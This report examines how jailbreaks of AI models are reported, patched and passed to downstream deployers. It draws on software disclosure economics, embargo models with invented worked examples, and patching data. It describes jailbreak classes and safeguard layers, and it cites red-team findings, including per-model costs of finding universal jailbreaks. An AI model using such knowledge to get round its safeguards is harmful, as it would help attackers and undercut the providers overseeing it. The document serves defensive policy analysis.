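# Disclosing and fixing model jailbreaks across downstream deployers

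## How jailbreaks are reported, fixed and passed down to deployers

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so it produces something its maker meant to block, such as help with a cyberattack or a weapon. The organisation that trains a model (the provider) usually sells access to it, and other organisations (deployers) build products on it. Some providers publish the model itself for anyone to run and alter. A flaw in one model can therefore affect many products, and the same technique often works on competitors' models too. People in software security have faced similar problems for decades, including when to tell the public about a flaw, how to get a fix to every affected system, and who coordinates the work. It is less clear how much of their approach carries over to AI models.

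A safeguard is anything that stops harmful output, and providers use several at once. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists access controls, safety training, classifiers and offline monitoring. Safety training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests. A classifier is a smaller AI system that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. Offline monitoring looks for patterns of misuse in past traffic, so someone whose jailbreak succeeds may still lose their account later.

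Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal ones, which unblock a wide range. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, offers a working test: a jailbreak is universal if the same added text draws forbidden answers to many different requests. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models. By contrast, CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of attack without a universal jailbreak, though testers still found narrower ones. Anthropic thinks full robustness is probably impossible.

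Unlike a software patch, which is corrected code, a patch for a model is any safeguard update that blocks a known jailbreak. Where the provider makes the update largely determines who receives it. The provider can retrain the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output), retrain a classifier, change the system prompt (standing instructions that come before every conversation), or tighten monitoring.

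### One fix in five forms of deployment

In June 2026, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic controls every layer of its own apps, so the classifier takes effect there as soon as the company switches it on, and users don't have to do anything.

A wrapped deployment is a product, such as a tutoring site or a coding tool, that calls the provider's hosted model through its programming interface (API). The deployer's software names a model ID in each request. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind an ID stay fixed, while the safety classifiers and other systems around them can change. A classifier fix therefore reaches the product without any action by the deployer. Retrained weights ship under a new ID, so deployers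 must switch to that ID to get them. Old versions can remain available for months. OpenAI, for example, gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns call for faster retirement.

Deployers can also add safeguards of their own. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises them to filter content, limit the length of inputs, require users to log in, attack their own product in testing, and give users a way to report problems. OpenAI itself sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly score high, and cuts off access if they continue, usually after seven days. It recommends but does not require that deployers attach an anonymised identifier to each end user, which lets it block one person instead of the whole organisation. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* notes that the company's API safeguards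 differ from those in Codex, its own coding product, so a successful test of a fix in one is weak evidence that the fix has reached the other.

Cloud companies also resell models, and how they divide the layers with the provider varies by cloud. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, written for Amazon's European sovereign cloud, Amazon keeps most customers' Fable 5 traffic for up to 30 days, scans it for abuse and may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag. Amazon does not share the retained material with Anthropic, the model's provider, so Anthropic cannot spot a new jailbreak in those records. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic itself operates the Claude service there, even on Microsoft's infrastructure, and reviews the content its safety systems flag.

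Cloud providers add filters too. Google screens images sent to Claude for child sexual abuse material, and Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* distinguishes this filter from those that ship with Anthropic's models. Microsoft turns on filters for OpenAI's models by default, including one against jailbreaks, and lets customers reconfigure them. A customer could therefore have the model developer's latest fix but a weakened cloud filter. Fixes can also arrive at different times on different platforms. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with the new classifier, it gave a date for its own platforms but promised the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds only "as quickly as possible".

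A fine-tuned derivative is a model made by further training an existing one. When the provider hosts it, the deployer supplies examples and the provider does the training. The result is a separate model, so retraining the base model later does not change it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes testing each new derivative in 13 safety categories and blocking its release if too many answers fail in any one category. Because that test comes at the end of training, it cannot cover a jailbreak found later. A provider's classifier can still screen the derivative's traffic. Repairing the derivative's weights is harder, since the deployer has to train again, and fine-tuning can itself weaken safety training.

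The option to fix a model by fine-tuning it again is becoming less available. From January 6, 2027, OpenAI will accept no new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform, though existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI shuts down their base models. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 in service for a year after it stops training them. During that year, deployers could still use those models but could not retrain them on Microsoft's platform.

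With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, whoever runs a copy controls every layer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that hosts of closed models can roll out a fix to everyone, while open-weight developers cannot guarantee that users adopt an update. Developers also cannot recall copies that have been downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month, and adds that users can trivially disable any filter that ships with such a model. Developers have only indirect ways to see what happens downstream. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) mentions fingerprints that trace a derivative to its source and technical monitoring of publicly hosted copies, but says these do not close the visibility gap.

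A patch for an open-weight model mainly protects well-meaning deployers with public-facing products. Someone who has the weights and wants harmful output has little need of a jailbreak, because they can remove the model's safeguards altogether by fine-tuning it.

| Form of deployment | Weights | Classifier | System prompt | Monitoring | Must the deployer act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Provider | Provider | Provider | Provider | No separate deployer |
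| Wrapped deployment | Provider, under a new model ID | Provider; deployer can add one | Deployer | Provider and deployer | Only to adopt new weights |
| Resold through a cloud platform | Provider, via the cloud company | Provider; cloud company adds filters | Customer | Cloud company or provider, depending on the cloud | For new weights, and to keep cloud filters on |
| Fine-tuned model hosted by the provider | Deployer, by training again | Provider | Deployer | Provider | Only to repair the weights |
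| Open-weight model or derivative run by someone else | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Whoever runs it | Yes, for every layer |

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (CERT/CC, 2017) observes that hosted services can often patch most customers quickly, while installed software stays unpatched until the deployer acts. Updating a classifier on a hosted model is like patching a hosted service, but releasing new weights is more like updating installed software, even when the provider hosts them.

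### Disclosure, embargoes and coordinators

Security researchers have long argued about how to report flaws. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* sets out the main positions. Under private handling, or no disclosure, only the finder and the vendor have the information, sometimes under a non-disclosure agreement. Some vendors prefer this because it protects their secrets. Under full disclosure, the finder immediately publishes everything, including a working demonstration. Supporters argue that customers deserve to know about defects in what they bought and can then press the vendor to act. However, attackers can also read the publication before a fix exists.

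Coordinated disclosure is the compromise, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes. Many people still call it "responsible" disclosure, a term CERT/CC avoids because it invites judgements about good and bad behaviour. In limited disclosure, the finder announces the flaw but withholds the technical details to slow attackers while the fix spreads.

CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated disclosures since its founding in 1988. A coordinator is a third party that passes a report to all affected vendors and sets the publication date. As CERT/CC describes its process, staff first check a report and decide whether to take the case, turning down some valid ones because of low severity or a lack of time. They then contact the vendor and set an embargo, the agreed period of secrecy, which typically ends 45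 days after the first attempt at contact. During the embargo, they help the vendor develop and test a patch and, where possible, share it privately with downstream vendors, the companies whose products contain the flawed component. The flaw receives a CVE identifier, a public reference number. The vendor and reporter see a draft notice a week or two before the parties publish on the agreed date.

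If a vendor doesn't reply, CERT/CC tries to warn the downstream vendors and normally publishes the flaw anyway. It may also publish early if there is significant evidence that attackers are already using the flaw.

Jailbreak reporting has only parts of this system. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that organisations receiving AI flaw reports do not pass them on by default, so a person who discovers a flaw in several companies' models must report it to each one. Their tool lets a reporter send one standard report to several recipients. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also criticise the secrecy terms of the bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws) that OpenAI and Anthropic run for weapons-related jailbreaks. These terms bind participants indefinitely, whereas a traditional embargo would lapse after a few months.

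### Where jailbreaks differ from software flaws

Fixing a jailbreak is less conclusive than fixing most software bugs, partly because jailbreaks succeed only some of the time. A software patch can often remove the faulty code, whereas a jailbreak fix may only lower the rate at which attacks succeed. The same prompt can fail, then work on a later try. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this by scoring how much skill and effort an attacker needs to turn a technique into a working attack. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1%, a hundred attempts give about a 63% chance. This estimate is pessimistic for the Fable 5 classifier, because its block rate was above 99%, the attempts may not be independent, monitoring may catch someone who keeps trying, and Anthropic expects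 what gets through to lack the detail an attacker needs.

The fix may also miss variants of the reported jailbreak. A classifier learns from examples where to draw the line between allowed and forbidden requests, and CNAS points out that this line is always an approximation, so some way around it remains. A retrained classifier may block one wording but let a reworked version through. CNAS therefore wants a government process that reproduces each reported jailbreak, tries variants, and tests them on models across the industry. The seriousness of the problem is disputed. Google has argued that fixing such issues takes long-term effort across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The 99% figure cannot resolve this dispute because it covers only the specific technique in the Amazon report.

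Unlike most software patches, tighter filters block more harmless requests. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, and acknowledged that the new Fable 5 classifier flags benign requests more often in routine coding and debugging. In a wrapped deployment, the deployer's customers receive those refusals. The classifier can change while the model ID stays the same, so the deployer may not know why its product has started refusing requests.

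The missing version number also makes it hard to tell which deployments a jailbreak affects. An administrator can usually look up a CVE identifier, see which software versions have the flaw, and check what is installed. Few jailbreaks have such an identifier, and a model ID does not show which classifier is placed in front of the model. Reports are often vague as well. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, but most reporting systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to free text.

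Severity is also less stable, because a jailbreak can become less dangerous without any fix as other tools gain the same capability. Anthropic's draft scale, which runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), measures what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond the tools already available. In the company's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

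Sometimes there is no obvious vendor to notify. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness shared by all classifiers trained with gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Its staff asked whom they should contact. The inventors of the method had not deployed the affected systems, and nobody had a list of the developers who had. A jailbreak that works across many models is easier to report because the large providers are known, but it is still hard to identify everyone who deploys their models or builds derivatives of them.

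### What the evidence has to answer

The main question about timing is whether the threat of publication speeds up fixes enough to justify the help that publication gives attackers. The answer depends on how soon someone else would find the same jailbreak independently (rediscovery) and how long a fix takes. CERT/CC's 45-day disclosure deadline is a software convention. Updating a classifier may take far less time, and fixing a fine-tuned derivative may take longer.

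Judging a fix's reach requires knowing what share of running systems receive it, how soon they receive it, and whether it still works against variants of the jailbreak and after further training. A provider's announcement that it has patched its own app gives very little of this information.

The least settled issue is who should pay for this work. Someone has to test each jailbreak on other companies' models, find and notify the deployers, and accept that a stricter filter will refuse some harmless requests. The provider is best placed to do some of this work, but competitors, deployers and the public get much of the benefit, so it is unclear whether providers will pay for enough of it on their own.

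## Economic models of when to disclose

In the 2000s economists began to model when to disclose software flaws, looking for the embargo that minimises total cost given how a self-interested vendor will respond. The best embargo depends on a few quantities that may differ greatly for jailbreaks, such as how soon attackers would find the flaw unaided.

### How a deadline changes one vendor's choice

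*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) provides the standard model. A social planner, representing a body such as CERT/CC, learns of a flaw on day 0 and announces a protected period, or embargo, of *T* days. The vendor then picks the day *τ* to release a patch. If *τ* falls after *T*, the planner publishes the flaw first and customers are unprotected from day *T* to day *τ*.

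The vendor weighs two costs. *C*(*τ*) is the cost of producing the patch, which falls as *τ* gets later because rushed work is expensive. *θ*(*τ*, *T*) is the loss that customers can expect from attacks, which rises with *τ*. The vendor bears only a share *λ* of that loss, between 0 and 1, for instance through lost sales. The planner counts all of it. They therefore want to minimise different sums:

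Vendor: *C*(*τ*) + *λθ*(*τ*, *T*)

Planner: *C*(*τ*) + *θ*(*τ*, *T*)

Publication enters through what attackers know. Let *F*(*s*) be the probability that they have found the flaw on their own by day *s*, and *D*(*x*) the loss if they have *x* days to use it before the patch arrives. In the simplest form of the model, the patch ends the loss:

If *τ* ≤ *T*: *θ* = ∫ *D*(*τ* − *s*) d*F*(*s*), with *s* running from 0 to *τ*

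If *τ* > *T*: *θ* = ∫ *D*(*τ* − *s*) d*F*(*s*), with *s* running from 0 to *T*, plus [1 − *F*(*T*)] × *D*(*τ* − *T*)

The integral averages over the days on which attackers might find the flaw themselves. The added term covers the case where they haven't found it by day *T* and learn of it from the publication.

The model is simplest if every day of attack costs customers the same amount, *d*. Before publication, each day without a patch costs them *dF*(*τ*) on average, where *F*(*τ*) is the probability that attackers already know of the flaw. After publication, each day costs them *d*. The vendor bears a share *λ* of these losses. In an invented example, *d* is 20, *F*(*τ*) is 0.5, *λ* is 0.3, and patching a day sooner would cost the vendor 4. While the flaw is secret, a day's delay costs customers 10 but the vendor only 3, so the vendor waits, even though patching sooner would save society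 6. Once the flaw is public, a day's delay costs the vendor 6, so it patches sooner.

When daily losses are constant, the vendor would patch on some late day if left alone, and on some earlier day if the flaw were already public. A deadline after the late day changes nothing. If the deadline falls between the two days, the vendor patches exactly on the deadline. If it falls before the early day, the vendor misses it and patches on the early day, leaving customers exposed to a public flaw in the meantime. The planner should therefore shorten the deadline until the extra cost of patching sooner equals the loss it prevents, but never set it before the early day.

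Arora, Telang and Xu find that the vendor typically patches later than is best for society, and that the planner should shorten the protected period to speed up the patch, sometimes so much that patch and disclosure coincide. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) note in *The Oracle's Gambit* that the best period is neither zero nor unlimited. When the deadline works perfectly, the patch is out by the time the public hears of the flaw, which prevents the harm that disclosing an unpatched flaw would cause.

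The planner's ability to hurry the vendor by threatening to publish depends on 1 − *F*(*T*), the probability that attackers still don't know about the jailbreak at the deadline. If they almost certainly know, publication does little extra damage but also gives the vendor little extra reason to hurry.

Arora, Telang and Xu extend the model in two ways that matter for jailbreaks. In the first, the share of users who install the patch depends on its quality, and a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch. In the second, some users can protect themselves without the patch by using a workaround. This gives the planner more leverage and shortens the best protected period, but it can raise total cost because users with workarounds impose costs on those without. For a jailbreak, the nearest equivalent to a workaround is a deployer's own filter, and a tutoring site that adds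 one may send the attacker to a site that hasn't.

Nizovtsev and Thursby, in *Economic Analysis of Incentives to Disclose Software Vulnerabilities*, are more favourable to open disclosure. In their game-theoretic model, posting a flaw in a public forum can be rational for software users who only want to limit their own losses, and under some conditions it leaves society better off. That result fits settings where the people at risk also run the software. This is roughly true of a deployer, but not of the eventual target of a cyberattack planned with a jailbroken model.

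### Whether the deadline is what produces the patch

Cavusoglu, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2007), in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, disagree with the usual case for deadlines. In their model, too, a coordinator sets a grace period, but they focus on whether the vendor releases a patch at all. They find that, with a single vendor, the best responsible-disclosure policy always results in a patch, whereas some other disclosure policies do not. They do not attribute this result to the threat of publication, since a vendor with no time limit may also release a patch, and a grace period does not always lead the vendor to develop one.

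A hypothetical example shows how a deadline could backfire. Suppose a vendor will suffer reputational damage worth 5 if it leaves a flaw unfixed. A patch costs 8 if rushed out in 30 days and 3 if not. With no deadline, the vendor pays 3 to avoid losing 5. With a 30-day deadline, avoiding that loss would cost 8, so the vendor accepts the loss, and it never patches the flaw if a late patch can't restore its reputation. But if publication raises the loss from 5 to 9, the vendor pays 8 to patch the flaw within 30 days, as supporters of the deadline expect.

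The disagreement depends largely on whether publicity harms the vendor more than rushing a fix does. The answer could differ between a large AI provider that can retrain a classifier quickly and a small company that has to fine-tune a model again. Theory alone cannot settle the question, but software patch records offer some evidence of how real vendors respond to deadlines.

Cavusoglu and co-authors also study a flaw that affects several vendors at once, which is closer to the usual situation with jailbreaks. The coordinator can set only one publication date. They find that no single grace period can guarantee a patch from every vendor, because vendors differ in their costs and potential losses. When the best policy gets every vendor to patch, its grace period falls between those the coordinator would have chosen for each vendor alone.

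The intuition for the second result is that the joint optimum must lie between the shortest and longest of the vendors' individual best periods, because any period below that range could be lengthened, and any period above it shortened, with a benefit in every case. Adding another vendor therefore doesn't always justify a longer embargo, since that vendor's own best period may be short.

In a further extension, the coordinator warns selected users before a patch exists, but this does not necessarily improve welfare. For jailbreaks, the comparable decision is whether to tell major deployers about a technique while the provider is still working on a fix.

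### A worked example with three vendors

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a jailbreak works on systems from three vendors. Each unfixed system causes 1 unit of harm a day while the jailbreak is secret and 10 a day once it is public. Vendor A fixes its system on day 5 and vendor B on day 30, however long the embargo lasts. Vendor C waits until the embargo deadline to release its fix, but needs at least 30 days to prepare it.

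With no embargo, A suffers 5 days at 10 units a day, and B and C suffer 30 days each at the same rate, for a total of 650. With a 30-day embargo, everyone finishes before publication, so the total is 5 + 30 + 30 = 65. With a 90-day embargo, A and B take as long as before, but C takes 90 days instead of 30, which raises the total to 125. The 30-day embargo is the best of the three options. A shorter one would expose vendors that cannot work faster, and a longer one would only let C delay its fix.

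Adding a copy of an open-weight model that nobody ever fixes changes the best of the three options from a 30-day embargo to a 90-day one. Over 180 days, the harm from that copy is 1,800 with no embargo. With a 30-day embargo, it is 30 while the jailbreak is secret and 1,500 afterwards. With a 90-day embargo, it is 90 and then 900. The total harm for the three options becomes 2,450, 1,595 and 1,115, respectively.

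The 90-day embargo is the best only of the options listed. After day 30, each extra day of embargo adds 1 unit of harm because C waits, but prevents 9 units from the unfixed copy. Total harm keeps falling until day 180, so the example favours not publishing at all within the period. A shorter embargo would do less harm only if there were more than nine vendors like C for every unfixed copy. This is a problem for anyone who defends a fixed deadline, because open-weight copies that nobody updates are common.

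Anyone who holds the weights can strip out the safeguards without a jailbreak, so the argument for secrecy may be wrong to assume that publication makes the copy ten times more harmful. If publication makes no difference to the copy, the copy adds 180 units of harm under every embargo. The totals become 830, 245 and 305, and 30 days is best again. The case for a longer embargo therefore depends on attackers who reach the copy through somebody else's product and can't change the weights.

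Two more variations test the assumptions that a patch ends the harm and that secrecy holds.

| Invented case, harm over 180 days | No embargo | 30 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three vendors, complete fixes | 650 | 65 | 125 |
| The same, plus an open-weight copy that is never fixed | 2,450 | 1,595 | 1,115 |
| Three vendors, fixes that leave 10% of the harm | 1,125 | 517.5 | 409.5 |
| Three vendors and the copy, with attackers secretly finding the jailbreak on day 10 | 2,450 | 2,135 | 2,735 |

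### When a patch does not end the harm

A longer embargo is still better in the third row of the table, which has no open-weight copy. If each fix leaves a tenth of the harm in place, harm to patched systems continues after publication, at ten times the rate it would under secrecy. In this example, the better embargo changes from 30 days to 90 once fixes leave more than about 3.6% of the harm. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 misses under 1% of attempts. If it left an equally small share of the harm, the shorter embargo would be better, but variants of the technique could easily push that share above 3.6%.

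It is hard to measure how many attacks still succeed after a fix, but tests by the research organisation FAR.AI give some indication. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) took most of their attack methods from public sources and adapted them. They expected that providers had patched the exact attacks that circulate widely, but that the underlying mechanisms still worked. They did not measure this separately, but the adapted attacks often succeeded against two of the four flagship models they tested, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

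A comparison of two Grok versions provides more direct evidence. The expert-assembled attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. For chemical, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber misuse, Grok 4.5 had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3. A disclosure model with a single patch date cannot represent changes like xAI's, which helped in one area and had no effect or a negative one in the others.

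Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, warned against applying lessons from software disclosure to AI, largely for this reason. Disclosure often helps software security, they argue, because vendors can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch fully removes the flaw, and it spreads easily. They contrast this with a weakness in master-key systems that a researcher published in 2003. It let anyone with one ordinary key work out the building's master key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Jailbreaks fall between these cases because a fix to a hosted classifier spreads even more easily than most software patches but is rarely complete.

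*C*(*τ*) also leaves out the harmless requests that a stricter classifier, introduced as a jailbreak patch, refuses for as long as it runs. A provider facing a short deadline might choose an overly broad filter because it is quick to build, leaving customers with the refusals. A planner who considered only the date of the patch would judge this a success.

When to disclose also depends on how quickly users adopt the fix. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal, in *Network Security*, study a vendor whose updates protect only the customers who install them, while disclosing the flaw helps attackers reconstruct it. Landolt and colleagues include the same effect in a simulation of software attacks, where they assume a patch takes nine weeks to reach every system. Attackers in the simulation can find a flaw independently or reverse-engineer it from the released patch. When adoption is slow, the share from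 reverse engineering peaks at 21% with one flaw and 54% with two. It falls to zero once roughly 45% of systems receive the patch each week. Updates to a hosted classifier easily exceed that rate, but updates to an open-weight model may not, and attackers can download them and compare the old weights with the new.

### When secrecy does not hold

An embargo protects people only while attackers don't have the flaw. In the last row of the table, attackers find the jailbreak on day 10 and tell nobody. C keeps waiting for a deadline that no longer protects anyone, so the 90-day embargo goes from the best of the three to the worst. If attackers might find the jailbreak on day 10 but otherwise never do, 90 days is still better than 30 as long as the probability that they find it is below about 44%. Without the open-weight copy, 30 days is better whatever the probability.

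Landolt and colleagues list three conditions under which the Arora model succeeds: attackers don't already know of the flaw, the vendor patches it before they discover it, and reverse-engineering the patch takes them longer than it takes to update the affected systems. They argue that AI agents weaken all three by making flaws easy for anyone to find and exploit. In their simulation, at the success rates they assign to Claude Mythos Preview, an attacker needs about seven weeks on average to find a software flaw and build an exploit, while a defender needs about ten to find it and to write, test and ship a patch. A private report saves the defender the search, which cuts its time to roughly the same seven weeks. The success rates are rough guesses from a panel of AI-simulated experts reading benchmark results, and they describe software exploits, not jailbreaks.

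Whether someone rediscovers a jailbreak may matter less than whether they find another that works equally well. Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, counting an attack as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. The cost was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. When an attacker can find a substitute for $58, keeping one jailbreak secret achieves very little, and so does fixing it. Secrecy is far more valuable for a model where searches find no universal jailbreak. A coordinator handling one technique that affects all four models would therefore have good reason to want different embargoes for different providers, which a single publication date rules out.

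Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, replaces rediscovery with substitution outright. Commey's model concerns the release of whole AI models and not the disclosure of flaws, but its condition for a useful head start carries over: defenders must finish deploying their protection before attackers obtain an adequate substitute and before the release date. Suppose defenders finish at a constant average rate of *μ* a day and attackers succeed at a rate of *r*. The probability that an embargo of *T* days gives a defender a useful head start is then

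*μ* / (*μ* + *r*) × [1 − exp(−(*μ* + *r*)*T*)]

If a fix takes 30 days on average and attackers take 90 to find a substitute, a 30-day embargo succeeds about 55% of the time and a 90-day embargo about 74%. No embargo can succeed more than 75% of the time. If attackers need only 10 days on average, that maximum drops to 25%. A 30-day embargo nearly reaches it, so beyond 30 days only faster fixes help.

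Secrecy can also fail because a participant leaks. CERT/CC notes that *N* participants form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten organisations all dealing directly with each other have 45 channels to manage. With a central coordinator, each organisation needs only one channel, but any of them can still leak. If each had an independent 2% chance of leaking, four providers would keep a secret about 92% of the time, and fifty organisations only about 36%. The 2% is invented, but the calculation shows why a coordinator might brief the providers and leave out most deployers, even though some of those deployers have to act before a fix reaches their users. CERT/CC advises participants to plan in advance for an early leak.

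### Who gains from publication, and who feels the pressure

The worked example treats all attackers alike. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication most helps attackers who can use a finding but could not make it themselves. Experts may already have it, and the least capable cannot apply it. Commey similarly argues that withholding a model does little to delay sophisticated attackers who have other routes, while opportunistic ones may gain almost the full benefit of a release. With a published jailbreak, the group that can use a finding but not make it is probably larger, because following a recipe takes less skill than exploiting most software flaws. The tenfold jump in the example may therefore be too low for casual misuse and too high for a well-funded state group.

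Timm and colleagues point out that attackers can also switch models. If they move to whichever system is still vulnerable, A's fix on day 5 prevents no harm until B and C have fixed theirs too. A then has less reason to hurry than the example suggests.

The Arora model also assumes that the losses fall on the vendor's own customers, who can complain or leave. Many victims of a jailbroken model would not be the provider's customers, so the provider's share *λ* of the harm is probably smaller unless the law makes it pay. A small *λ* also gives the vendor less reason to meet the deadline. In the first invented example, publication raised the vendor's daily loss from 3 to 6, which was more than the 4 it cost to hurry. With *λ* at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss rises only from 1 to 2, so the vendor still waits, and publication exposes people to attack without speeding up the fix.

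In that model, disclosure puts pressure on the vendor only by increasing attacks. A finder may be able to create some of that pressure without the attacks by announcing that a safeguard fails but withholding the working method. Timm and colleagues published failure counts for each named model but gave the unredacted transcripts only to the affected providers. If embarrassment alone is enough to make a provider act, this kind of limited disclosure could be justified earlier than any of the embargo calculations above suggest.

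## What software data show about disclosure, patching and attacks

Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to measure how much publishing a software flaw speeds up the vendor's patch, how many attacks publication leads to, and how often someone else finds the same flaw. Much of the data is old, and none of it comes from an experiment. People choose which flaws to publish and when, so a difference between published and unpublished flaws may result from that choice rather than from publication.

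### Whether publication speeds up the patch

The best-known estimate of how disclosure affects patching comes from Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws, and found that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch. Instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors fixed severe flaws faster and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Open-source vendors were quicker than closed-source ones.

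*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, the 2010 journal version by the same researchers, reports that disclosure raises the instantaneous probability of a patch nearly two and a half times. This matches the 137% increase in the earlier version, which is a factor of 2.37. The instantaneous probability is roughly the chance that a patch comes out today if none has come out yet, so the result is about how quickly patches come out, not how many flaws eventually get one. If that daily chance were constant, multiplying it by 2.37 would cut the average wait by 58%, for example from 50 days to 21. The researchers also found consistent results in a second public dataset.

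However, a simple plot of the data they released seems to show the opposite, with public flaws going unpatched for longer than those disclosed only to the vendor. The plot appears in Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) and covers flaws from 2001 to 2003. The post suggests that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. Timing could have a similar effect, because a vendor that fixes a flaw within a week leaves little time for anyone to publish it. The flaws that become public without a patch therefore probably include many that the vendor was already slow to fix.

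To account for severity, the author fitted a Cox model, a standard regression for waiting times, and concluded that private disclosure makes the wait for a patch 35% longer. This appears to be backwards, because a positive coefficient in a Cox model of the time to a patch means the patch comes sooner, and the author's averaged coefficient for private disclosure is positive. The effect also varies by year. For a flaw of average severity, the coefficients imply that vendors patched private flaws at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003. Only the 2003 figure fits the idea that public disclosure makes vendors patch sooner. The author calls the model's quality very poor, so the model does not overturn the journal result, but it is a reason to put less weight on the exact figure of 137%.

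The journal estimate could also be too high. A coordinator who knows that a patch is nearly ready may publish at about the same time, so publication and patching would coincide even if publication did not hurry the vendor. CERT/CC's choice of cases creates a similar problem. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues suggest that vendors respond faster to CERT/CC's cases because it communicates better with them and provides useful analysis. But CERT/CC turns down some valid reports, so the cases it accepts may also be ones that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway.

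A coordinator could get better evidence by randomly assigning 30-day or 60-day embargoes to low-severity reports and comparing how long the patches take. This would test whether the threat of publication speeds up patching, as the economic case for deadlines requires. Existing estimates mostly concern what vendors do after a flaw is public.

### What publication and patches do to attacks

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, picked 328 flaws at random from a public database. They used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate traffic, to count attempts to exploit each flaw during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. In each period they classed a flaw as secret, published without a patch, or patched. Only 44 of the flaws were attacked, so a few of them could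 strongly affect the results.

The estimates depend heavily on the method. One method compares how attacks on each class of flaw changed from one period to the next. Another is a regression that gives every flaw its own baseline. The table shows the estimated change in attacks per host per day.

| Method | Publishing a secret flaw | Patching a published flaw | Publishing and patching a secret flaw together |
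|---|---|---|---|
| Change between periods | +0.74 | −0.48 | +0.25 |
| Regression with a baseline for each flaw | +0.11 | +0.17 | +0.28 |

Both methods link publication to more attacks, but they give opposite results on whether patching a published flaw reduces or increases attacks. A third model accounts for the age of each flaw and patch, and for the many flaws that drew no attacks. It implies that patching a published flaw prevents about 31 attacks per host per day. That is hard to believe as a typical effect, because published flaws averaged only 0.45 attacks per host per day and patched ones 0.07. At most, the estimate applies to the few flaws that attackers used heavily.

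The timing of the first attack is more useful for setting embargoes. The first attack came an average of 40 days after a flaw was published without a patch, and 16 days after one was published with a patch. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang infer that attackers learn from the patch how to exploit the flaw. This is plausible, but flaws published with a patch may differ in other ways from those published without one. The honeypots also record attempted attacks rather than losses, and they miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

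Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, according to their post for LSE Business Review. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a course summary by Siddharth Bhattacharya. After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms than after limited disclosure, and a firm that had not yet been attacked was more likely to suffer its first attack on any given day. The total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks also ended sooner.

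Mitra and Ransbotham think attacks end sooner under full disclosure because countermeasures are put in place faster, and attackers abandon a method when it stops working. They therefore do not conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their evidence for faster countermeasures is indirect, because the alerts record only attacks. The same number of attacks may also do more harm when they come earlier, since more systems are probably still unprotected.

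They also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when people reported many flaws, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy security staff. If so, coordinators should avoid publishing during a rush of other reports.

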